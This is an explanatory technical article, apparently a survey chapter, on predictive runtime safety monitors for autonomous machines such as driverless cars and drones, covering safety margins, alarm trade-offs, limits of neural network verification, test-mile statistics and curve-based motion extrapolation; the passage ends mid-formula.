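# Predicting unsafe behaviour in autonomous systems that are hard to analyse

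## What a predictive safety monitor does

A predictive safety monitor is a program that runs beside an autonomous system and estimates, many times a minute or second, whether the system will soon break a safety requirement. An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without step-by-step human commands, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a warehouse robot. Many of these machines contain learned components, such as image recognisers or controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. Engineers can rarely show before deployment that a learned component will behave well in every situation, so a monitor watches the machine in use and warns while there is still time to act.

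### A small car and a wall

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through a corridor with right-angled turns. The car carries a LiDAR, a laser range finder that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in up to 1,081 directions. Ten times a second, the network converts those distances into a steering angle. The throttle is constant, and the car reaches about 2.4 metres per second. At the end of every straight, the car will hit the wall ahead unless the network's next few steering commands turn it in time.

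The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. This car's state consists of two position coordinates, the speed and the heading. The *controller*, here the neural network, picks the next command. The car and controller form a loop, because each command changes the state, the new state changes the LiDAR readings, and the readings determine the next command. A slightly odd steering angle therefore changes the network's later input, so the car can be unsafe even if the network behaves well on its own.

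If the monitor's builder has no access to the network, the car is a *black-box system*, meaning that the monitor can observe only the car's behaviour, not its inner workings.

A *safety property* is a precise statement of what must never happen. Ivanov and colleagues used "the car is never within 0.3 metres of either wall". The *safety margin* turns this into a number. If x is the state and d(x) the distance in metres to the nearest wall, the margin is

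φ(x) = d(x) − 0.3

and the property holds as long as φ(x) ≥ 0 at every moment. A car 2.7 metres from the wall has a margin of 2.4, and a car 0.2 metres away has a margin of −0.1. Several requirements fit into one margin if one takes the smallest: for a car that races against an opponent, *Winning a Won Game* (2026) uses the lesser of the clearance to the track boundary and the clearance to the other car.

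A system can have a positive margin and already be unable to avoid a violation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. For the small car, assume brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second every second. From 2.4 metres per second it needs 2.4² / (2 × 4) = 0.72 metres to stop. Braking therefore has to start while the margin is at least 0.72 metres, or at least 0.3 seconds before an unbraked car would break the property.

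The *fallback* is the simpler and safer behaviour that takes over after a warning, which for this car is braking to a stop. A quadcopter might hover, or hand control to a person, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes. The *lead time* is the time between the first warning and the violation it warns of, and for this car anything under 0.3 seconds is useless. The *horizon* is how far ahead the monitor predicts, so the lead time can't exceed it.

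### The task in symbols

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, state the task as follows. Let τ be the time between two observations and h the horizon, counted in observations. At time t the monitor receives the states seen so far,

…, x(t − 2τ), x(t − τ), x(t)

and returns its estimates of the next h safety margins,

φ(x(t + τ)), φ(x(t + 2τ)), …, φ(x(t + hτ))

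or a summary of them, such as the smallest value or the first time the value turns negative. The simplest alarm rule is to warn when the smallest predicted margin is below zero.

Suppose τ = 0.1 seconds and the car is driving straight at the wall at full speed, with a margin of 2.4 metres. A monitor that assumes the car will carry on like this predicts margins of 2.16, 1.92, 1.68 and so on, reaching exactly zero at the tenth step. With h = 10, it does not warn yet. One observation later, the tenth predicted margin is −0.24 metres and the monitor warns, 0.9 seconds before the margin would reach zero, which leaves ample time to brake. With h = 3, the forecast is just as perfect, but the first warning comes only when the margin is down to 0.48 metres. The car needs 0.72 metres to stop, so it comes to rest six centimetres from the wall, well inside the forbidden strip.

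Some monitors return only yes or no. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) distinguishes these from quantitative monitors, which return a measure of how well the system satisfies a safety requirement, such as the safety margin. A yes-or-no monitor would return "safe" whether the forecast margin was 0.01 metres or 2 metres, although the 0.01-metre forecast deserves less trust.

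Often the past does not fix the future, because people walk about and sensors are noisy. The monitor then returns a probability. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define the risk as the probability that the system breaks its specification within the next h steps, given its path so far. Their example is an aircraft that approaches a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor does not know where the vehicles are, only where the cameras place them, so it has to estimate the risk from observations:

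risk(t) = P( φ < 0 at some point in the next h steps | observations up to t )

A predictive safety monitor raises an alarm when its estimate of the risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Even the best possible monitor can misjudge a particular landing, because two different situations on the runway may produce the same camera readings. Skurka and colleagues therefore look for *cautious* monitors, whose risk estimate is never lower than the best possible monitor's.

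### Verification, testing and ordinary runtime verification

Verification before deployment tries to prove that no run of the system can break the property. For the corridor car, this took between one and three hours, on average, for each slice of starting positions a few millimetres wide. The proof also covered a model without the reflections that made the real car crash. Testing takes less work but covers only the runs that someone tried. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor needs about two thousandths of a second per observation on a personal computer. It can be this quick because it considers only one run, from the present state, over the next second or so.

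A predictive monitor also differs from a safety certificate in that it assesses the current run rather than all possible runs. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system certified as safe with probability 0.99 may still be in one of the 1% of runs that are unsafe. The paper shows ten runs of a simulated system that has to keep a value inside a band between time steps 150 and 250. Half of the runs succeed, so the estimated probability of success before a run starts is 0.5. After the first 100 steps have been observed, a forecast of the remaining steps gives a much more confident estimate for that run.

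The earlier work is still useful when a system has a monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the learned component provides capability, the monitor determines whether that component may keep control of the machine, and a backup controller takes over if it may not. Engineers establish in advance that the backup controller is safe.

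Ordinary runtime verification also watches a running system. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an execution step by step and gives one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or undecided. "Violated" means that no continuation could still satisfy the property. This suits safety properties because, by definition, every run that breaks one has a finite beginning after which no later behaviour can undo the violation. With a black box, every continuation counts as possible, so the verdict on the corridor car stays "undecided" until the car crosses the 0.3-metre line, then changes permanently to "violated". It never becomes "satisfied" while the car keeps driving.

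Knowledge of the system can help a monitor reach a verdict earlier. With a model of the brakes, a monitor could declare a crash unavoidable before the car travelling at 100 miles per hour touches the wall. But by then it is too late for a fallback to prevent the crash. A predictive monitor gives warnings while the verdict is still "undecided". It predicts what will probably happen if nobody intervenes, so it will sometimes be wrong. It can also withdraw a warning if the forecast changes, for example because the car turns.

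("Predictive analysis" of concurrent programs shares only the name: it examines one run of a program with parallel threads for errors that a different ordering of the same events could have caused.)

### False alarms and missed alarms

A *false alarm* is a warning that no violation would have followed. A *missed alarm* is a violation that no warning preceded. Write TP for correct warnings, FN for missed alarms, TN for correct silences and FP for false alarms. Two rates follow:

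true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

true negative rate = TN / (TN + FP)

The true positive rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor gave a warning, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless situations in which it gave none. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines danger by what would happen without corrective action, because a correct warning that leads to braking prevents the violation that would have confirmed it.

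In the wall example, suppose the monitor forecasts a smallest margin of 0.1 metres at two different corners, and that this is the last forecast early enough for the car to brake in time. At the first corner the network turns as usual and the car passes with 0.15 metres to spare. At the second it turns a little late and the car ends up 0.05 metres inside the forbidden strip. A monitor that warns below zero gives no warning at either corner and misses the violation. Raising the threshold to 0.2 metres makes it warn at both, which catches the violation but adds a false alarm at the first corner. No threshold can separate the two corners, because the forecasts are identical. In general, raising the threshold can only add warnings, so on any given set of runs it never increases missed alarms or reduces false ones, and improving both requires a better forecast.

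Luo and colleagues note that a system which always warns has no missed alarms but no practical use. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses a stop rule for a mobile robot that came close to this. The rule used a person's sideways position and ignored their distance. In a laboratory test with one participant, it produced 0.0% false negatives and 65.0% false-positive frames. The paper attributes the needless stops to the rule's geometry, not to the sensor.

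Lengthening the horizon also makes a monitor more cautious, and Henzinger and colleagues measured the drawbacks. They simulated small racing cars that had to stay at least 0.5 metres from the track boundary, with observations every hundredth of a second. Some controllers steered towards the most open space ("follow the gap"), while others tracked a planned path ("pure pursuit"). The counts are numbers of simulation steps, so one badly taken corner adds many to the total.

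| Controller | Horizon (steps) | Missed alarms | False alarms | True positive rate | True negative rate | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the gap | 50 | 711 | 36,329 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 47 |
| Follow the gap | 100 | 298 | 177,354 | 0.997 | 0.738 | 98 |
| Pure pursuit | 50 | 269 | 33,049 | 0.999 | 0.986 | 50 |
| Pure pursuit | 100 | 2,155 | 238,744 | 0.991 | 0.901 | 97 |

For the gap-following cars, doubling the horizon removed 413 missed alarms but added about 141,000 false ones, or about 340 for each miss avoided. The share of warnings that were false rose from 27% to 64%. The true negative rate of 0.738 makes this hard to see. Harmless steps were far more common than dangerous ones, so even a modest error rate on them produced false warnings that outnumbered the correct ones.

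For the path-tracking cars, both error rates rose with the longer horizon. Forecasting one second ahead is harder than forecasting half a second ahead, and a worse forecast can err in either direction. In both cases, the longer horizon added roughly half a second of lead time. Neither error rate measures lead time, so a warning one step before the violation counts as a true positive even though it comes too late to keep the car from hitting the wall.

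### Where the forecast comes from

One way to forecast the car's motion is to fit a curve to its last few positions and extend it, as Henzinger and colleagues do. This requires no knowledge of the network, but the forecast is wrong when the network abruptly changes the car's motion.

Another is a model of what is physically possible. From the car's speed and the limits of its steering and brakes, a program can compute the *reachable set*, meaning all the states the car could be in at a given future time, and warn if any of them lies in the forbidden strip. Hobbs and colleagues note that computers have only recently become fast enough to do this for non-trivial systems during operation. The method can be too cautious, because a car in a narrow corridor could nearly always swerve into a wall, so the program would nearly always warn.

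A probabilistic model also includes how likely each movement is. Skurka and colleagues learn one from simulated runs, using ranges instead of exact probabilities where there is little data. A trained predictor works without the model during operation. Cairoli and colleagues use a slow, exact checker to label many example states as safe or unsafe, then train a neural network to reproduce those labels quickly. This adds a second learned component whose errors must be bounded.

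The last source is the learned component itself. A reflective wall gives the steering network LiDAR readings unlike those it trained on, and its internal signals may look unusual before the car's path does. A machine that works from camera images may not have a short list of numbers, such as position and speed, to watch. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) monitors such machines through embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts an image. An unfamiliar signal is weaker evidence of danger than a predicted collision, because many unfamiliar corridors are safe to drive down.

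## Why machine-learned systems are hard to analyse in advance

The corridor car was unusually well suited to mathematical proof because its network takes a short list of measurements as input and its safety property is a single inequality, yet the proof still took hours. A car in city traffic relies on camera images, drives among people whose possible movements nobody can list, and runs software that its makers keep changing.

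### No exact description of a pedestrian

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. With ordinary software, engineers write a requirement and then instructions that meet it, so a checker can compare the two. A learned component has no such instructions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists the difficulty of specifying learned components as one of seven main challenges for certification.

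Safety requirements such as "the car must not hit a pedestrian" are hard to express in terms of an image recogniser's input. They concern objects and spatial relationships, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, while the recogniser receives only a grid of colour values. An exact check would need a rule that sorts every possible grid by whether it shows a pedestrian. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) puts the number of possible images of 1,000 by 600 pixels at 256^(1000 × 600 × 3), which has more than four million digits. A rule that sorted them all correctly would itself be a perfect pedestrian recogniser, making the network unnecessary.

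Researchers usually settle for a narrower property, *local robustness*. They take one input c whose correct label they know and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every input x within a distance r of it:

|x − c| ≤ r ⇒ label(x) = label(c)

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks turn the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft into advice such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The researchers grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known advice into clusters and checked the region around each cluster. They proved 125 regions free of any wrong advice and ruled out particular wrong answers in another 52. The proofs don't cover inputs between these regions, so the researchers propose run-time guards that detect such inputs and trigger a fail-safe action.

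For images, the regions can be tiny. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks, includes a recogniser of indoor objects that must give the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving this is far from proving that a network can recognise a pedestrian in the rain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem set, which replaces the missing definition with a generator, a network that produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. The verifier can then check every image that the generator produces from a range of inputs. This brings the property closer to "a vehicle ten metres away", but the proof does not cover vehicles that the generator can't depict.

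People who choose training data face the same gap. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical uses, mainly in the car and telecommunication industries. One had received a requirement that images contain a road, but it did not specify what properties the road should have. Another wanted to know how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain or snow.

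### Exact checking can take exponentially long

ACAS Xu largely escapes this difficulty because its inputs are a few measured quantities. Engineers can require, for example, that it never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove such properties for 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. If z is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs z. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero.

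Once somebody fixes which units are on, the whole network becomes a linear function. A fast standard method, linear programming, can then determine whether any input that fits this pattern breaks the property. But n units allow up to 2^n patterns, and for 300 units this is

2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver treating each unit of a neural network as an either-or choice may have to check exponentially more cases as the number of units grows. With enough units, a computer that checked a billion cases a second would need more than 10^73 years to check them all.

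A cleverer method might avoid the enumeration, but Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. One half of this result is reassuring: a proposed counterexample is easy to check, because one only has to run the network on it. The other half is that finding a counterexample is as hard as solving logic puzzles in which many conditions must hold at once. Networks can encode such puzzles. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes

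y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. Build one such unit for each condition, add some units that exclude inputs other than 0 and 1, and sum the values of y. The sum can equal the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for all these puzzles, and nobody knows of one. VNN-COMP even includes 100 networks built from logic puzzles in this way. Their answers are known in advance, so they reveal bugs in the verifiers.

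NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their algorithm could ignore many of the units during a search. Early checks of the ACAS Xu properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. So networks of this size could be checked despite having 2^300 possible patterns. The exponential growth matters more for networks with thousands of times as many units, where a verifier may be unable to ignore nearly all of them.

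### Errors accumulate when a controller moves a machine

Because a controller and its machine form a loop, safety also depends on physics. Engineers describe many such machines as *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a car that coasts until its emergency brake comes on. In the 1990s Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke and colleagues proved, in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, that even quite simple classes of hybrid system have an *undecidable* reachability problem. No program, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every system in such a class whether that system can reach a forbidden state.

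The proof shows that a hybrid system can work as a computer. A continuous quantity can store a whole number k, for instance as a position of 1/2^k, and the switches can carry out the steps of a program. A method that could answer every reachability question could therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

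The result assumes unlimited time and perfect precision, but an engineer wants to know what one machine can do over the next few seconds. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set guaranteed to contain every state the machine can reach in that time. If the set contains no forbidden states, the machine is safe. If it does contain some, the machine may be able to reach them, or the estimate may just be too loose.

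The looseness can grow quickly. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to either side of its line and the controller corrects half of the error at each step. The true range shrinks to half a metre, then a quarter, and after ten steps to about a millimetre. Now suppose a crude analysis records that the position lies within 1 metre and the correction within half a metre, but forgets that the correction always points back towards the line. It has to allow for a car that is 1 metre to the left and steers another half metre left. Its range grows by half at each step, and after ten steps it is

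1.5^10 ≈ 58 metres

Modern tools track the connection between state and command, so their errors grow far more slowly but don't vanish. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for such tools, includes a simulated spacecraft that must keep its speed below a limit for 40 seconds as it docks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report that simulated runs look stable while the set computed by one tool, CORA, "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, completed the proof only with the range of starting speeds halved.

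Splitting the starting region into small boxes keeps the errors down but can take much longer. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes and almost an hour to prove that a simulated four-rotor drone reaches its target height within five seconds. CORA proved the same thing in 33 seconds, so a good way of representing sets can matter more than computing time. Frequent commands are also a problem. A pole balanced on a moving cart receives 50 commands a second for ten seconds, and most of the tools could not handle the repeated interaction.

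### The surroundings keep changing

Every proof about a machine assumes something about its surroundings, and the assumption can be wrong, as it was when the corridor car met reflections that its model didn't include. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, say that many automated machines operate in an open context, which nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every combination of conditions. A manhole cover can cause a false radar echo, and lens flare can distort a camera image. Cars from other manufacturers may follow different norms of behaviour, and no single company controls how they interact with its own cars.

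Even a good description goes out of date. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a machine encounters in use and those in the data used to train or calibrate it. A new kind of scooter or a rebuilt junction can cause it even if the car itself has not changed. Engineers can add the scooter to the next data set, but they cannot test the car on objects that nobody has thought of yet.

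*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) contrasts this with standard safety engineering, which deals with deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings and usually relies on a human as the last resort. An aircraft autopilot can hand control to a pilot, but an automatic emergency brake must act before a driver could take over, so a predictive monitor for it also needs an automatic fallback.

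Rueß and Burton separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty that machine learning adds. Hand-written software would also have to handle the manhole cover and the unfamiliar scooter. A neural network adds its own uncertainty, for instance because a small change in the image can produce a large change in the output. A better network reduces this added uncertainty but does not reduce the variety of things that can appear on an open street.

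### Engineers may not see inside a component

Verifying a network mathematically requires access to its weights, the numbers set by training. Four of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed could observe only a learned component's inputs and outputs. One said that a supplier refused to share the details. When the machine did something wrong, this engineer couldn't tell whether it had misclassified an object, planned badly or carried out a good plan badly.

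This undermines a standard method of safety analysis, in which engineers trace how a fault in one part spreads to others and causes a failure. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, offers little help either. It gives guidance on acceptable fault rates for hardware, but for software, one interviewee noted, it prescribes a development process and gives no failure rates.

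A monitor can work without the supplier's secrets, but it has some of the same problems. Five interviewees found it hard to choose what a monitor should measure and when it should raise an alarm. Cars also have little spare computing power to run one. One interviewee objected that safety now depended on the monitor instead of the learned model, when it should depend on both together. Ten interviews with participants chosen for variety can't establish how common these problems are. The supplier's secrecy is a commercial decision, so better mathematics alone will not remove it.

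Retraining causes a related problem even when a company owns every part, because a proof about the old weights does not automatically apply to the new ones. Engineers can rerun the verifier on a small network overnight, but replacing evidence from road tests takes much longer.

### What clean test miles can prove

Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a fatal crash, independently of the others. The probability of n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

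(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

This "rule of three" applies to any repeated trial. A robot arm that completes 300 test runs without an accident might still average one accident per hundred runs.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the rule to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is no worse, one needs

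n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, such distances were far beyond any driverless fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to September 2025, including about 31 million in the last three months. At that pace, the total would pass 275 million around the end of 2026. But the rule requires miles without a death, and the human figure includes deaths that another driver caused. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a person died. Counting such a crash against the taxi would raise the required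 distance by well over 100 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same. If the company changes the driving software, the new version has its own p, and the old miles count only as far as the two versions behave alike. Take a fleet that drives ten million miles a month and receives a major update every two months. Each version then collects 20 million miles, and a clean record bounds its death rate at

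3 / (20 × 10^6) = 15 per 100 million miles

or about fourteen times the human rate. The new version may well be safer than the old one. Its own record just can't establish this before the next version replaces it.

Engineers can test the rate of less serious events in fewer miles because those events are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, for which the rule requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. But injuries predict deaths only if the ratio between them is the same for machines as for people. It may differ, because a driverless car might rarely scrape a bumper yet occasionally fail to see a person on the road. Simulation and deliberately difficult tests find faults faster than ordinary driving does. To turn their results into a rate, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads, which again depends on an open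 environment.

### What verification can do now

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, and 13 tools entered in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found counterexamples in the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

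The networks that people want to use in vehicles and robots are far larger. A robot policy is a learned function that turns what a robot sees, and often an instruction, into movements. OpenVLA, an openly available policy from 2024, has 7 billion parameters. Nvidia's open driving model Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion, roughly 70 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP.

| Network | Size | State of verification in 2026 |
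|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | All 186 questions answered |
| Controllers checked together with physics (ARCH-COMP) | At most 1,000 neurons | Most benchmarks solved by at least one tool, for seconds of motion |
| Classifiers of small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 questions answered by the best tool |
| OpenVLA robot policy | 7 billion parameters | In neither competition |
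| Alpamayo 1 driving model | 10 billion parameters | In neither competition |

The second row, ARCH-COMP, is the most relevant to a moving machine because it tests what happens when a network steers something, whereas VNN-COMP mostly tests a single pass through a network. The ARCH-COMP controllers have at most five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 12 benchmarks of 2025 and found that essentially the same cases were solved and unsolved, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some. Network size alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between verification and practice. Verifying a driving model in this way would also require a mathematical model of the street and of the camera images it produces.

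Training can make a controller easier to verify. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simulated robot drives to a goal past an obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, but only 2.3 seconds for one whose training accounted for uncertainty about the robot's state.

Image classifiers become less accurate when they are trained so that their robustness can be proved. Ladner and colleagues list one such network that labels 83.5% of small test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in the colour values would alter the correct answer. When the permitted change was 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could give such a proof for only 35.5%.

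The proofs have limits. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary can change. Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main track, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Verification today suits small controllers, advisory networks with a few measured inputs, and the fallback, which engineers can keep small.

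### Does progress in machine learning raise the need for prediction?

One reason machine-learned systems are hard to analyse in advance is that newer designs remove the separate parts that engineers used to check. Păsăreanu and colleagues analyse a car in which one network recognises traffic lights and separate software applies the brakes. They can prove that the car stops within three seconds whenever the network outputs "red", then study the network by itself. An *end-to-end* model, which turns camera images directly into driving commands, may have no signal that means "red". Without that signal, engineers can't divide the proof in this way and have to check the whole model at once.

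Better models also make new uses attractive. A firm would not send a machine that often fails into a crowded kitchen or let it drive without a person at the wheel. Once failures are rare enough, the firm may do both, removing the person who used to catch them.

Designers can make learned systems easier to analyse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends keeping a layer between the learned parts and the controls that explicitly describes objects and their relations, so that people can check it. Machine learning can also help people build tools to check these systems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026 with 3,108 answers, ahead of tools that other groups had developed for years.

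A more basic objection is that better models leave a monitor with fewer accidents to prevent, for example if a new network does the same job as the old one and causes a tenth of the accidents. A program with no learned part can also be as hard to analyse as a learned one if it has to drive through the same street. The undecidability of hybrid systems does not depend on neural networks, and the racing controllers in the monitoring experiments of Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues followed hand-written rules.

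Rarer failures are harder to find by testing. By the rule of three, confirming a tenfold fall in the failure rate takes ten times as many clean trials. A team can find a fault that appears once in a thousand runs during an ordinary test campaign, but it will probably first meet a fault that appears once in ten million runs after release. Engineers will therefore know less about the failures that remain, but this does not show that harm will increase, because harm also depends on how much the machines are used. If the failure rate falls tenfold while the number of machines grows a hundredfold, accidents rise tenfold. If the fleet stays the same size, accidents fall, and the case for a monitor weakens even though testing has become harder.

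Failures are also harder to predict when they are rare. Suppose a monitor warns in 99% of dangerous situations and stays silent in 99% of harmless ones. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, about 9% of its warnings are correct. If a better driving model reduces the rate of dangerous situations to one in 100,000, only about 0.1% of warnings are correct, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. There are also fewer failures from which to train a better monitor.

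Progress in machine learning therefore increases the need for prediction mainly when it leads people to deploy machines where a failure does more harm or where no person can step in. When a better network does the same job, with the same driver ready to brake, the need for prediction falls.

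## Extrapolating the motion observed so far

A monitor can record a machine's path and extend it into the future without any information about the controller. This takes very little computing. It often works over a fraction of a second, because a heavy machine cannot change its speed or direction instantly. How far ahead it works depends on the type of curve used to extend the path, the accuracy of the readings and how abruptly the controller acts.

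### Time to collision

The simplest forecast assumes that everything keeps its present speed and direction. *Time to collision*, a measure from the early 1970s, is then the distance divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (v_F − v_L)

Here d is the gap between two vehicles, v_F is the speed of the rear vehicle and v_L is the speed of the front vehicle. If the rear vehicle is not faster, the time to collision is infinite. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15, has a time to collision of 6 seconds. Collision-avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, widely use this measure.

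This formula covers only motion along one line. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, simulated 30 scenarios in which a lorry with a semitrailer cuts in front of a car. An existing two-dimensional version, which assumes that both vehicles point the same way, identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes. New versions that account for the separate headings of tractor and trailer identified 14, without any better knowledge of what the drivers would do next.

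*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time to collision more generally, as the first moment two road users would touch under any chosen model of motion. With most such models, the measure is much less valid at intersections. *HERMES* (2026), which concerns conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, gives two reasons. The measure can produce a false alarm when someone is already braking or swerving to avoid the collision, and it can miss a hazard that does not yet show in anyone's motion.

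There is also no agreed time to collision at which to warn. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), many encounters where it falls below 1.5 seconds end safely.

### A curve through the last few readings

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) extrapolate along a curve instead of assuming constant velocity. Their method, *Taylor-based predictive monitoring*, uses Taylor's expansion, which approximates a smooth curve near a point from the curve's value, slope and higher derivatives at that point.

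Suppose a car drives towards a wall, and a sensor measures the distance x every τ = 0.1 seconds. The monitor stores the last three readings, which are 12.16, 11.04 and 10.00 metres. The user chooses how many readings to keep, and a curve of order n needs n + 1 of them.

The monitor then estimates the derivatives by *backward differences*, which compare the latest reading with earlier ones:

velocity ≈ (x(t) − x(t − τ)) / τ = (10.00 − 11.04) / 0.1 = −10.4 m/s

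acceleration ≈ (x(t) − 2x(t − τ) + x(t − 2τ)) / τ² = (10.00 − 22.08 + 12.16) / 0.01 = 8 m/s²

The velocity is negative because the distance is shrinking. The acceleration is positive because it is shrinking ever more slowly, which means that the car is braking. These estimates give a polynomial for the distance s seconds from now:

x(t + s) ≈ 10 − 10.4s + ½ × 8 × s² = 10 − 10.4s + 4s²

Finally, the monitor evaluates the polynomial at every step of the horizon, computes the safety margin there and warns if any margin is negative. In this example, the margin is the distance to the wall.

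| Seconds ahead | Distance at constant velocity (m) | Distance on the second-order curve (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.80 | 5.80 |
| 1.0 | −0.40 | 3.60 |
| 1.3 | −3.52 | 3.24 |
| 1.5 | −5.60 | 3.40 |

At constant velocity, the car would hit the wall after 10 / 10.4 = 0.96 seconds, so a monitor based on time to collision would give a warning. The second-order curve reaches its lowest point, 3.24 metres, after 1.3 seconds, so no warning is needed. This is the kind of false alarm that *HERMES* describes, since the driver or controller had already reacted.

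After 1.3 seconds the curve rises again, as if the car were reversing away from the wall, whereas a real car that brakes to a halt stays there. The polynomial doesn't account for brakes or top speeds, so a long enough forecast always becomes absurd.

Traffic engineers have a related measure for two vehicles on one line, *modified time to collision*. *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) gives it as

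MTTC = (−ΔV ± √(ΔV² + 2ΔA·d)) / ΔA

where ΔV and ΔA are the differences in speed and acceleration between the rear and front vehicles. For the car and the wall, ΔV = 10.4, ΔA = −8 and d = 10. The number under the root is 108.16 − 160, which is negative, so the equation has no solution and the measure predicts no collision. It holds only as long as the accelerations stay constant.

The Taylor-based method is more general because it extrapolates the whole state and then computes the margin. This matters when a car turns a corner, because the nearest wall may change from the one ahead to the one beside it. The distance to the nearest wall then has a kink that no smooth curve fits well, but the car's position has no kink there.

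### How large the error can be

Henzinger and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the prediction error, on the assumption that the machine and its controller behave smoothly. One part of the bound comes from cutting off the Taylor expansion after a few terms. The other comes from estimating derivatives with readings that lie some time apart. Let A be the largest acceleration that occurs during the readings and the forecast, and J the largest *jerk*, the rate at which the acceleration changes. If the readings are exact, the error of a second-order curve s seconds ahead is at most

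J·s³/6 + (A·τ/2)·s + (J·τ)·s²/2

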